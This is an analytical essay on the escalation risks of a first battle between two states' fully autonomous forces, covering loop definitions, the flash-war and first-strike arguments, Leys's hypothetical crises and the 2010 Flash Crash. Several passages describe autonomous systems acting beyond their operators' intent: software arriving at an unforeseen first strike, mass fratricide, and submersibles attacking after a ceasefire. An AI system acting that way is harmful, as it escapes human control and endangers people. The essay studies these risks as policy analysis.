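# What could go wrong when the fully autonomous forces of two states first fight each other

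## What a first battle between autonomous forces would be

A first battle between autonomous forces would be an armed clash between two states in which weapons on both sides choose and attack targets without a human decision. The event is hypothetical, but some armed forces already own weapons that can find and strike a target by themselves. Nobody can be sure how two such arsenals would behave against each other, or whether the two governments could stop the fighting before it grew into a war that neither wanted.

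A first battle between autonomous forces meets three conditions. First, both sides are states, which have reserves, allies and sometimes nuclear weapons to escalate with. This excludes militias and criminal groups. Second, weapons on both sides select and attack targets without a human approving the attack. Third, what one side's machines do changes what the other side's machines do next. If one country's drones hit a fuel depot while the other's hit a barracks, and neither group reacts to the other, the third condition isn't met. Neither side can fully rehearse how the two forces will interact, because neither has the other's software to test against.

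An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. "Selects" here means only that the weapon's software compares what its sensors detect with a stored description, such as the emissions of a radar or the outline of a vehicle, and directs the attack at whatever matches. A *fully autonomous force* is a group of such weapons that also moves, coordinates and reacts to the enemy without human decisions during the engagement. This requires much more, because a machine can be autonomous in one function and not in others. UA.News' *A Ukrainian ground drone carried out its first combat mission* describes a robot that drove itself along 93 per cent of a 20-kilometre supply route, with a person taking over for 1.4 kilometres. The robot was largely autonomous in movement but had no autonomy in attack.

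### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on the subject usually describe human control of a weapon in terms of a "loop" of observing, deciding and acting. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but a person watches and can veto an attack. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody is involved in the attack after launch. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) takes this scheme from the advocacy group Human Rights Watch.

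A weapon with a human on the loop satisfies the second condition, because the human can veto its actions but does not approve them. The veto's usefulness depends on how much time the human has to use it. Leys argues that once the loop runs faster than humans can react, the supervisor becomes irrelevant at best and dangerous at worst. Two forces with attentive supervisors could therefore fight much as they would without any, at least for the first seconds or minutes.

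The US Department of Defense sorts weapons differently in its policy, Directive 3000.09. Before the latest revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in the department's policy. The current version, from January 2023, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) shows that the definition explicitly includes weapons whose operators can override them, so it covers both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons. A *semi-autonomous* weapon may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

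The boundary of that second category is unclear. The directive's examples of a target group are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then hunts for individual tanks that may not have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a human has still selected the target.

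The U.S. Department of Defense directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department has never formally defined "appropriate". A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive. A week later, Gallego (2026), a U.S. senator, asked the defense secretary in a letter what safeguards would remain if the revision sped up fielding or shortened testing. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to have become public by late November, so the 2023 wording is the latest available.

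The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that there is no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses wording close to the Pentagon's but adds that, as a result, the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. By that definition, a weapon that picks one tank out of an approved formation could count as autonomous, while the Pentagon could call it semi-autonomous. Governments have moved somewhat closer to a common text. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that negotiators in Geneva agreed in early September 2026 on a description of such weapons and the limits that should apply to them, though the text was still unpublished in October. The wider conference that followed ended on 21 November with a plan to "elaborate"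 a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

### Four borderline cases

A remotely piloted drone is easy to classify. A pilot watches through its camera, chooses the target and orders the attack, so a human is in the loop and the weapon fails the second condition. Even if two fleets of these drones destroyed each other with no soldiers nearby, people would still be fighting the battle.

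The next kind of weapon is a drone whose operator picks the target and whose software flies the last stretch. This is called *terminal guidance*, or last-mile autonomy among soldiers in Ukraine. The operator marks a vehicle on the screen, the software locks on, and the drone keeps following the vehicle even if jamming cuts the radio link. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that can circle before it dives, worked roughly this way, with a person flying it until the final dive. Nobody can intervene in those last seconds, but a human chose the target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous, not fully autonomous.

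An observer may be unable to tell a drone that finishes a human's attack from one that picks its own target. The two can share an airframe, a camera and a computer, as the Hindustan Times points out, and differ only in the software and in whether a person made the final choice. Policy can also limit a weapon to less autonomy than it is capable of. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American firm Anduril, which can recognise and track targets by themselves and which the company markets as having an operator on the loop. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator nevertheless makes the final decision on each attack. A single change in the rules of use would let the same drones attack without that decision.

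A ship's missile defence does count as an autonomous weapon when it is in automatic mode. The Phalanx is a close-in gun system that US Navy ships carry as a last defence against anti-ship missiles. The ship could be lost if a sailor had to approve each shot, so the crew can set the system to detect and engage incoming missiles automatically. The crew is then on the loop, and the Pentagon's definition classes the Phalanx in this mode as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. A Phalanx firing at a missile is still not a battle between autonomous forces if a person on the other side chose the ship as the target, because only the Phalanx has selected its own target.

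The last case is Israel's Harpy, a *loitering munition*, meaning a weapon that stays in the air until it detects something to strike. It has been able to detect and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Its operators launch it without naming the radar it will hit, which puts them out of the loop, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The operators choose only a class of target, and "any radar in this area" is about as loose as "any armoured vehicle", which Just Security doubts is specific enough for a semi-autonomous weapon.

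The last two cases, combined, show that the definition does not require futuristic equipment. Suppose one state's Harpy flies at the radar of another state's air defence, and the air defence, in automatic mode, fires at the Harpy. Weapons on both sides have selected targets without approval, and the defence has reacted to the munition. The munition might also react, depending on its design, but if it just keeps flying towards the signal, the third condition is only half met. The exchange would also last seconds and involve no coordination, so the machines would not count as fully autonomous forces. Analysts worry about a longer and larger battle, in which groups of weapons on each side keep adjusting to those on the other.

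### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and it can be intentional or unintentional. The remedy depends on how it happens, because better engineering may prevent a misfire but won't correct a government's misreading of its opponent.

*Accidental escalation* follows from an event nobody intended. Leys's example is a weapon that fires the first shot of a conflict because of a glitch. The 2012 version of the Pentagon directive, excerpted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists many causes of such failures, including malfunctions, coding errors, degraded communications, enemy cyber attacks and human error.

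*Inadvertent escalation* occurs when a state acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on the other side. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, identifies a possible source in Chinese military writing about using limited force as a deterrent. A state might launch a small strike to show what its weapons can do and discourage an attack, but the opponent could mistake the strike for the start of an attack and retaliate.

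In *deliberate escalation*, a government raises the level of fighting knowing that the other side will see it as an increase. Sacks's example is the *fait accompli*, in which a state escalates quickly and on several fronts at once to get what it wants before the opponent can respond.

Autonomous weapons create one case that is hard to place in this scheme. Besides the glitch, Leys considers a weapon whose software arrives at a strategy of striking first, which its commanders never foresaw. The weapon has not malfunctioned, and its commanders deployed it deliberately, but no person intended the shot. The case fits best under accidental escalation, although an engineer looking for a fault afterwards might find none.

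Sacks expects machines to make deliberate escalation easier, because a government that risks few casualties faces less political resistance at home to launching an operation. But having few casualties could also make restraint easier, since a government that has lost only machines has no dead to avenge and may be more willing to let the loss pass. Which effect would be stronger is an empirical question, and it is hard to know where to look for evidence.

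### Evidence about a battle nobody has seen

No battle on the public record up to late November 2026 appears to meet all three conditions. In the closest reported case, 28 Ukrainian ground robots met Russian drones near Lyman in eastern Ukraine (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*; 24 Канал, *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*). But people steered the Ukrainian robots by remote control.

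Leys argues that scholars can study such a battle before it happens by applying what they know about crises to what they know about the weapons. He considers educated guesses less risky than waiting until the weapons are mature, though he concedes that much of the best research is classified. He also points out, against his own optimism, that armed forces will keep replacing their systems, so whatever they learn from an encounter between two older systems may not apply to the newer ones.

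Theory can show how a battle might go wrong and which assumptions the result depends on. Sacks, for instance, considers a naval blockade of autonomous weapons that will attack any foreign vessel within a set distance. He finds the stand-off most stable when the weapons would behave predictably and the defender has made this clear to the approaching side. He gives no probabilities, however, and the approaching ships in his example have crews, so his analysis does not cover an encounter between two autonomous forces.

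Rival programs already respond to each other in financial markets, games and simulated air combat, and these contests leave detailed records. The records can show that interacting programs produce results their owners did not intend. They are weaker evidence of how often weapons would do so, because a stock exchange or a simulator has fixed rules and reliable data, while a battlefield has smoke, jamming and an enemy who tampers with the sensors.

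Accidents with automated air defences are the best evidence on how people and automated weapons fail together. They involve real weapons and crews under pressure, and investigators have sometimes been able to reconstruct them minute by minute. But the weapons hit aircraft with people aboard, not an enemy's autonomous weapons adapting to the fire. The accidents also can't provide a failure rate by themselves, because nobody publishes a comparable count of the times the systems worked.

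Unlike the other sources, the war in Ukraine offers evidence from fighting against an opponent who adapts, in a radio environment that nobody controls, but autonomy there is hard to prove. Шподарева (2026), in *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, relays a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that Ukrainian drones found and killed soldiers by themselves in a trial about two years earlier. Mediafax's *Război ca în filmele SF* describes footage of a Ukrainian ground robot catching a Russian drone in a net and calls both machines autonomous, but the footage cannot show who, if anyone, was controlling either. The evidence is firmer for a Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, but only because investigators recovered its computer from the wreckage and found it unencrypted. A small clash that met all three conditions could well have left no public trace. Even with better forensics, these drones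 could reveal little about how a clash of machines would affect two states still at peace, because Russia and Ukraine were already at war.

*Wargames* address that question. In these exercises, players make the decisions of opposing sides, and a control team or a set of rules determines the results. Wargames can show how officers and officials reason when they hear that a machine has fired, and what they overlook. But the players know that nobody will die, and there are usually few sessions. The organisers also decide in advance how the weapons behave, so a wargame can test how people respond to a machine failure but not whether the failure would happen.

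Researchers can easily rerun a simulated crisis many times, changing one detail at a time, with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, playing the governments. These simulations measure how language models behave under particular instructions. Cabinets may behave differently, and the software in the weapons is a different kind of program. The targeting program on a cheap Russian drone, for example, is a classifier that recognises a single class of object, according to the Hindustan Times.

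## How contact between two autonomous forces could go wrong: the theory

A fully autonomous force can fail on its own because of a fault in its sensors or software. Its owners can look for such faults in peacetime by testing the weapons against their own decoys and jammers. Other failures arise only when two forces meet, because they come from how each side's software responds to the other's. A state's own tests won't reliably reveal these failures, and most theoretical worries about a first battle concern them.

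### Failures inside one force

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, treats a failure as a loss of control, in which the weapon no longer does what its operator intended. Paul Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In his account the damage depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the weapon carries on before a person can correct it. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can stop it after the first mistake, but an autonomous weapon could, in the extreme case, go on attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Such a loss of control can start in several ways:

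- *Misidentification.* The software matches the wrong object to its stored description. Leys gives the examples of a minivan that the software takes for a tank and, harder still, a journalist's camera that it takes for a weapon.
- *Distribution shift.* The weapon meets conditions that differ from those of its training and testing, such as smoke, snow or a vehicle with unfamiliar equipment on its roof. Scharre calls the underlying weakness brittleness. Within the conditions its designers planned for, a machine may outperform a person, but outside them it has no common sense to fall back on.
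- *Deception.* The enemy causes the shift on purpose, with decoys, false signals or a cyber attack. Sacks expects armed forces to practise more deception even in peacetime, because an opponent with bad data will build unreliable weapons.
- *Lost communications.* A weapon that has lost contact keeps following its last orders after they have become wrong. Leys points out a trade-off here, since a weapon without a radio link is harder to hack but also harder to call back.
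- *A shared software fault.* Weapons of one type run the same program, so a flaw in one is a flaw in all of them. Scharre warns of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side.

Even a rare error matters in a large force. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon makes a wrongful attack in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and that the whole force has 1,000 encounters a day during a tense stand-off. If the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack in a day is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10 per cent. Over 30 days it rises to about 95 per cent.

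The weak part of this calculation is its assumption that errors are independent, which fails if they share a cause. Suppose the average is still one error in 10,000 encounters, but every error comes from a single flaw that shows up only in unusual weather, on one day in 100. The chance of any wrongful attack within a month falls to about 26 per cent, but on the day the weather arrives the force makes about ten. An opponent might accept one wrongful attack as an accident, but ten in a day would look like an offensive. A trial in ordinary weather would never find the flaw, however long it ran, and an enemy who discovered it might be able to trigger it by imitating the weather.

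### Failures that need two forces

The failure that theorists discuss most is feedback. Each side gives its weapons a rule for answering an attack, and two rules that are sensible separately may together produce a fight that grows with every exchange. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, compares this with game theory's prisoner's dilemma. In the dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Software that maximises the chance of winning an engagement may escalate every time for the same reason, even if this causes a wider war that harms both sides.

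Signals can also fail. A captain who wants to avoid a fight can turn the ship away, fire a warning shot or wait, and another captain will probably understand. Targeting software registers only what its designers gave it categories for, so it may not account for the turn, and it may classify the warning shot as an attack.

Finally, the two sides may be unable to stop together. Neither can safely switch off its weapons first, because everything they protect would be exposed to an opponent that was still firing. Nobody has the authority to halt both armies at once, as a stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article therefore doubts that human supervision is enough without a way of halting every side, and suggests that supervision alone might only delay the escalation.

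### Why neither side can test the encounter

Neither side will be able to test its weapons against the other's software, because each will keep its software secret. An enemy who knew exactly what triggers a weapon could avoid triggering it or trigger it on purpose. Leys argues that a perfectly predictable weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable one. If he is right, states will have to accept some unpredictability to compete, and they will never be entirely sure how even their own weapons will behave.

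A state can still build a stand-in for the enemy from intelligence reports and captured weapons, then run thousands of simulated battles against it. The results will show only how its force performs against its own guess about the enemy. The computer scientist David Parnas made a version of this objection in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, a 2023 article in the Texas National Security Review, revives his argument. Parnas wrote that fire-control software has to contain assumptions about the enemy's weapons, and that the enemy can make some of those assumptions wrong on the day of battle. He added that military software normally becomes reliable because people repair it in the field, and that programmers had flown to navy ships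 by helicopter to do this. They couldn't do the same in a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes, and a battle between autonomous forces could be shorter.

Sacks thinks states should test more openly, because an opponent who has watched the weapons work knows what will set them off and has less reason to gamble. But open tests also help the opponent design countermeasures, and they show how a force behaves against its owner's targets rather than against another force that reacts. EFF (2018), a digital-rights group, called the interactions between deployed military systems "impossible to model". That is probably too strong, because engineers could model two simple response rules quite well if they knew what the rules were.

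### How quickly an exchange could grow

The simplest model of feedback uses one number, *r*, the ratio of each response to the attack it answers. After *n* exchanges, an attack is *r* to the power of *n* times as large as the first one. Suppose, again for illustration, that each exchange takes 10 seconds and that people intervene after 5 minutes, or 30 exchanges. If each response is 1.2 times the last, the force in use has grown about 237-fold by then. If each response is 0.9 times the last, it has shrunk to about 4 per cent of its original size, and the fight has almost died out.

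Ammunition may run out before the five minutes are up. At a ratio of 1.2, a fight that opens with a single drone needs 237 drones for the thirtieth response, and by then the two sides have launched about 1,400 between them. If each side had only 300 within reach, one of them would fall short at around the twenty-fifth response, just over four minutes in. Intervening earlier makes a large difference, because after one minute, or six exchanges, the attacks have only tripled in size.

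The two sides may use different ratios. Suppose one force answers every attack with 1.4 times as much force. If its opponent answers with 0.7 times as much, each full round multiplies the force by 1.4 × 0.7, or 0.98, and the attacks shrink by about a quarter over 15 rounds. If the opponent instead answers with equal force, the same software makes the attacks grow about 156-fold in the same five minutes. Its owners can't predict which will happen by studying only their own rule.

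Real weapons would not follow a fixed ratio, because they would hide, miss, wait for better targets and lose track of each other. The flash-war argument also depends on the ratio being above 1, and there is no reason in the model to expect that rather than a ratio below 1.

### The flash-war argument

A *flash war* is fighting that automated systems on both sides escalate faster than people can intervene. The name comes from flash crashes in financial markets, such as the one in 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. Scharre argued to general readers that this could happen in war, first in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) and later in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. The argument starts from the premise that speed wins battles, which puts armed forces under pressure to let machines decide. The two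 sides' machines then interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and some of these interactions escalate. People cannot follow events quickly enough to intervene, and no outside authority can stop the fighting. To count as a war, the fighting must also spread beyond the machines that started it. Critics dispute each of these steps.

**Armed forces will hand over decisions to machines.** Even a good radio link delays a weapon's response to an operator's command, so a force that doesn't need the link can act sooner than one that does. Altmann and Sauer (2017) argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that this advantage drives a race for speed. They cite Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions only where events move faster than people can react, such as in cyber warfare. He conceded that a rival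 more willing to delegate might force the country to reconsider. Scharre expects the change to take decades and says senior American officers still want people to keep control.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* makes the most thorough case against this step. It argues that current AI automates prediction, which means using stored data to fill in missing information, but leaves people to judge which outcomes matter and how much. Companies succeed with AI where data is plentiful and the goal is settled, while in war data is scarce, the enemy corrupts it, and even allies disagree about the goal. Machine learning also works best when the thing it learns changes slowly, so AI would work less well in war if it made war faster. The article concludes that fully autonomous robot armies "may be simply impossible" and that armed forces will get more from automating logistics and administration.

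This is a good argument against robot armies that run whole campaigns. It is weaker against drones fighting at sea or in the air, where there are fewer kinds of object to tell apart, and the article accepts that armed forces already automate some narrow combat tasks. Governments may also field software that doesn't work well. Parnas complained that colleagues who knew the missile-defence software couldn't be built wanted the project to continue anyway, because it might pay for good research. More recently, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) quotes the US Secretary of War's call to adopt AI at "wartime speed". If the sceptics are right about the technology's limits but wrong to expect institutions to be cautious, the risk of an accident rises.

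**The interaction will be unpredictable, and it will escalate.** Leys supports the claim of unpredictability with AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the world's best player of the board game Go in 2017. When DeepMind released games that AlphaGo had played against itself, experts described the strategies as coming "from an alternate dimension". But an unpredictable interaction does not necessarily escalate. The two forces might freeze, lose track of each other, or waste their ammunition on decoys.

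The argument that surprise leads to escalation assumes that the machines answer each attack with more force than they received. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article attributes this to the goal of winning, but designers choose that goal and can limit it. Altmann and Sauer, critics of these weapons, report that supporters hope a machine without fear or an instinct for self-preservation can hold its fire longer than a soldier. In the model, that restraint would push the ratio below 1. But commanders might raise it again if the enemy learned that it could attack repeatedly and meet a weaker response each time.

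**People will be too slow.** CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) treats human control of fighting at machine speed as an unsolved problem. The usual objection is that weapons take time to reach their targets. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs four minutes to cover 10 kilometres, however quickly its software chose the target. Nuclear warheads in the Cold War would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, according to Altmann and Sauer. A government that can survive the attack has good reason to spend those minutes checking the warning, because the warning might be false and responding in the first second achieves little more than responding in the tenth minute.

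The objection greatly narrows the range of battles in which a flash war is plausible. Ten-second exchanges would require forces that were already close together or intermingled, or weapons that act almost instantly, such as cyber attacks, jamming and lasers. Those fast fights could still disrupt slower ones. For instance, a cyber exchange that happened to disable one country's early-warning computers might look like preparation for a nuclear strike, and officials would have only minutes and poor information with which to interpret it.

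**The fighting will spread.** Critics doubt this because few wars seem to have begun purely by accident. There is no agreed count, partly because historians dispute what an accident is, but many dangerous incidents did not lead to war. The Forge, an Australian military journal, describes three that began with drones. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone and bombed the drone's base in Syria. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16, Israel struck targets near Damascus, and Russia helped to end the exchange. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump ordered a strike, cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and chose cyber attacks instead. In 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea while trying to dump fuel on the drone's sensors.

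The Forge presents these incidents as evidence that drones encourage escalation through what economists call *moral hazard*, the tendency of people to take bigger risks when they don't bear the consequences. Iran would probably not have sent a crewed aircraft into Israeli airspace, and Russia might have kept its distance from a crewed aircraft over the Black Sea. Moral hazard plausibly explains how the incidents began, but all three stopped short of a wider war, and the strikes near Damascus came after the loss of a crewed aircraft. The article acknowledges contrary research by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, whose wargames suggest that the loss of a drone provokes milder retaliation. In all three cases, presidents and generals, not machines, decided how to respond, and they had time to change their minds. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what happens after the first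 few minutes of a flash war than of what happens during them.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an escalation with no natural end. In this hypothetical, leaders write "red lines" into the software of enormous drone fleets to look tough in negotiations. One crossing sets off an automatic counterattack that crosses a deeper line on the other side, and so on, until almost everybody is dead. Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to avoid and give it no probability. The scenario's least convincing assumption is that leaders would keep hesitating to reverse the process, for fear of looking weak, while their own populations died.

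### The first-strike argument

A government could also start a battle deliberately, because it thinks shooting first is safer. During the Cold War, analysts called a weapon destabilising if it added to the incentive to attack in a crisis, especially before there was time to gather information. Altmann and Sauer take this definition from a 1985 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment and apply it to autonomous weapons, which they expect to make crises less stable.

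If two states each own a large drone swarm, and either could destroy most of the other's drones on the ground in a surprise attack, each government has a reason to launch early and knows that the other does too. Johnson's *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare* describes the result as a "use-them-or-lose-them" situation that is most dangerous between nuclear powers. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, adds that autonomous weapons able to attack nuclear forces could threaten a state's *second strike*, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that doubted its second strike might feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons while it still could.

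Secrecy makes this worse. Sacks borrows from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who called a world "doubly dangerous" when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Classified software puts autonomous weapons in that position, because outsiders can't see whether a swarm's task is to guard a coast or invade one. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the effect of AI on stability probably depends as much on what a state believes the technology can do as on what it can actually do. A government could therefore strike first because it fears a weapon that it wrongly believes will work.

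Horowitz (2026) argues that the effect of AI on nuclear stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. A state that is confident it can retaliate does not need to win the opening round of a drone battle. This reassures countries with well-hidden nuclear weapons, but not countries with none. Autonomy could either weaken or strengthen the case for striking first, depending partly on how the drones are designed and based. A thousand cheap drones spread over a hundred sites are harder to destroy in a single blow than forty aircraft at two air bases.

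### Signals of restraint

Rivals in a crisis try to show that they will fight if they must and that they would rather not. Scharre doubts that machines can do the second. A commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not to start a war, and the soldiers will judge what this means. He also cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose warning system reported five incoming American missiles in September 1983. Petrov reported a malfunction, partly because he distrusted the new system and partly because an attack with only five missiles made no sense. Software would have needed instructions to consider both. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, objected that newer language models can be trained to be cautious and seem able to reason about such things. That may be true, but the software in a small drone is usually much simpler than a language model.

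People also misread each other, and in one respect a machine might be clearer. In Sacks's naval blockade, nobody has to guess whether an officer will have the nerve to fire, provided that the autonomous weapons are reliable and the approaching side knows it. If the weapons are unreliable, the defender can bluff only until the other side finds out and is tempted to test them. If they work but were tested in secret, the opponent may not believe the warning. Even when the weapons are reliable and the other side knows it, the blockade only communicates a threat. The weapons will treat a ship that enters the zone by mistake and tries to leave like any other intruder, unless a programmer planned for that case.

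Theorists also disagree about whether sending machines shows determination. Sacks reports the view that a state can demonstrate resolve by visibly switching its weapons to autonomous mode, since it gives up the chance to back down. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that a government that risks only machines shows nothing about how much suffering it would accept, and that an opponent who wants to find out may attack civilians or extend the war to places without robots. Both claims can be true, because switching to autonomous mode makes the threat of a first shot more credible but tells the opponent little about what the government will do once its machines are gone.

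### Chinese views on controlling escalation

Scharre notes in his Foreign Policy article that Chinese military academics have speculated about a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat moves faster than humans can make decisions. Sacks describes a second strand of Chinese thought, in which victory depends on controlling escalation, so that Beijing can raise or lower the pressure on an opponent in predictable steps. The two ideas are hard to reconcile, because a commander can't regulate a conflict this way if nobody can follow the fighting.

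Sacks finds a similar tension in a 2013 report from China's Academy of Military Science, which recommended unpredictability as a way to strengthen deterrence. Autonomous weapons would make China's forces less predictable to its opponents, but also to their own commanders. Another concept, "latent warfare", means placing autonomous weapons near important targets before a conflict and activating them when it begins. An opponent who discovered such weapons in peacetime could easily conclude that an attack was imminent. Sacks is mainly concerned that the Chinese writings don't assess which acts of deterrence an adversary would see as escalation.

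He also thinks the Communist Party's desire for central control of the military gives China a reason to delegate less to software than its technology allows, while the Party's distrust of its officers' judgement gives it a reason to delegate more. His account stops in 2023 and relies heavily on translations and studies by American institutions, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese planners think now.

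### Five hypothetical crises

Leys works through five imagined crises to see where autonomy would calm governments and where it would provoke them. He bases each on real precedents, but the scenarios can only show that an outcome is possible.

In Leys's most hopeful scenario, a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish jet carrying prominent politicians. Russia says that its autonomous targeting system may have malfunctioned, and nobody can check. Turkey demands that its NATO ally, the United States, take military action. Because of the doubt, the United States can instead call for inspections and a withdrawal of the batteries without accusing Russia of aggression. "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb," Leys writes. But he adds that leaders may still hold the weapon's owner responsible, and may retaliate to protect their credibility. A state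 that fired on purpose could also claim a malfunction, since nobody could check.

The next crisis takes place over disputed islands in the South China Sea. A Chinese drone harasses an American F-35 fighter and its four autonomous escorts. One escort's software classifies the drone as an imminent danger to the pilot, and the escort, too close to shoot, rams it. Both governments protest and send more uncrewed patrols. Leys thinks the governments would be less likely to escalate than if a pilot had died, and compares two real events of 2016. Iran's detention of ten American sailors in January caused an outcry in the United States, while China's seizure of an American underwater drone in December caused little reaction. But because uncrewed patrols are cheaper, there would be more of them, and more encounters between machines. He concludes that autonomy may make this kind of crisis more likely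 but less dangerous. Whether the total risk rises or falls depends on which effect is larger, and he doesn't estimate either.

Two of the crises concern commitments. In the Korean crisis, Congress wants robotic sentries to replace American soldiers near the border with the North. The soldiers help deter an invasion partly because they would die in one, which would make it very hard for a president to stay out of the war. Robots can't serve that purpose, so South Korea might trust the alliance less and arm itself, possibly with nuclear weapons. Washington could restore the commitment by programming the robots to attack automatically and cut off contact with their commanders once enough Northern troops cross the border. A glitch or a large military exercise could then trigger the robots and start a war. The other crisis is a humanitarian intervention against a dictatorship with strong air defences.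 Stealthy autonomous aircraft make a threat easier to carry out, which may make it more believable. The dictatorship has no comparable force, so this crisis reveals little about a battle between two autonomous forces.

The last crisis is the only one in which autonomous weapons on both sides clearly meet. During a period of tension in the South China Sea, an American autonomous aircraft classifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system as hostile and fires first. The clash destroys both machines, along with the logs that might have shown why either acted as it did, and each government accuses the other of starting the conflict. In the fighting that follows, each side knocks out much of the other's communications. Before that, the United States has sent a few autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese warship they find. Two weeks later the United Nations arranges a ceasefire,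 but the submersibles cannot receive the news, and one sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Strait of Malacca. American officials have to admit they can't recall the rest until they rebuild their satellite network, and China walks out of the talks.

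## What happens when competing algorithms meet in markets, games and simulated air combat

Leys's clash between two autonomous machines in the South China Sea is imaginary, but programs with rival owners already compete on stock exchanges, and researchers have had them compete in games and flight simulators. No government had to decide whether to go to war over any of these encounters, so we can learn little from them about whether a battle would spread, but more about what competing programs do to each other before people can step in.

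### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points, then regained much of the loss. The fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official reconstruction by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and share trading. The account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, begins at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, when a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

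That rule created a feedback loop. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and seldom hold much for long. Each time they resold contracts, the resale counted as new volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. If it kept to its 9 per cent target, roughly 390,000 contracts changed hands in those 13 minutes. The heavy trading made buyers look plentiful when they were running out. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who bought and sold through the day without building up large positions never held more than 6,000 contracts between them.

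Standing offers to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts on the morning of May 6 to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. and about 1,000 roughly four minutes later, according to Berman's *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), a speech about the SEC's investigation. The gap between the best buying and selling prices stayed narrow for much of the decline, so traders who relied on that gap had little warning.

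In the last part of the fall, the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts, according to CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade. The drop triggered an automatic safeguard that paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 so that new orders could arrive. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

By then the fall had spread to shares, partly because some traders bought the cheap futures while selling the matching shares to profit from the difference. Many shares reached their lowest prices after the futures had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

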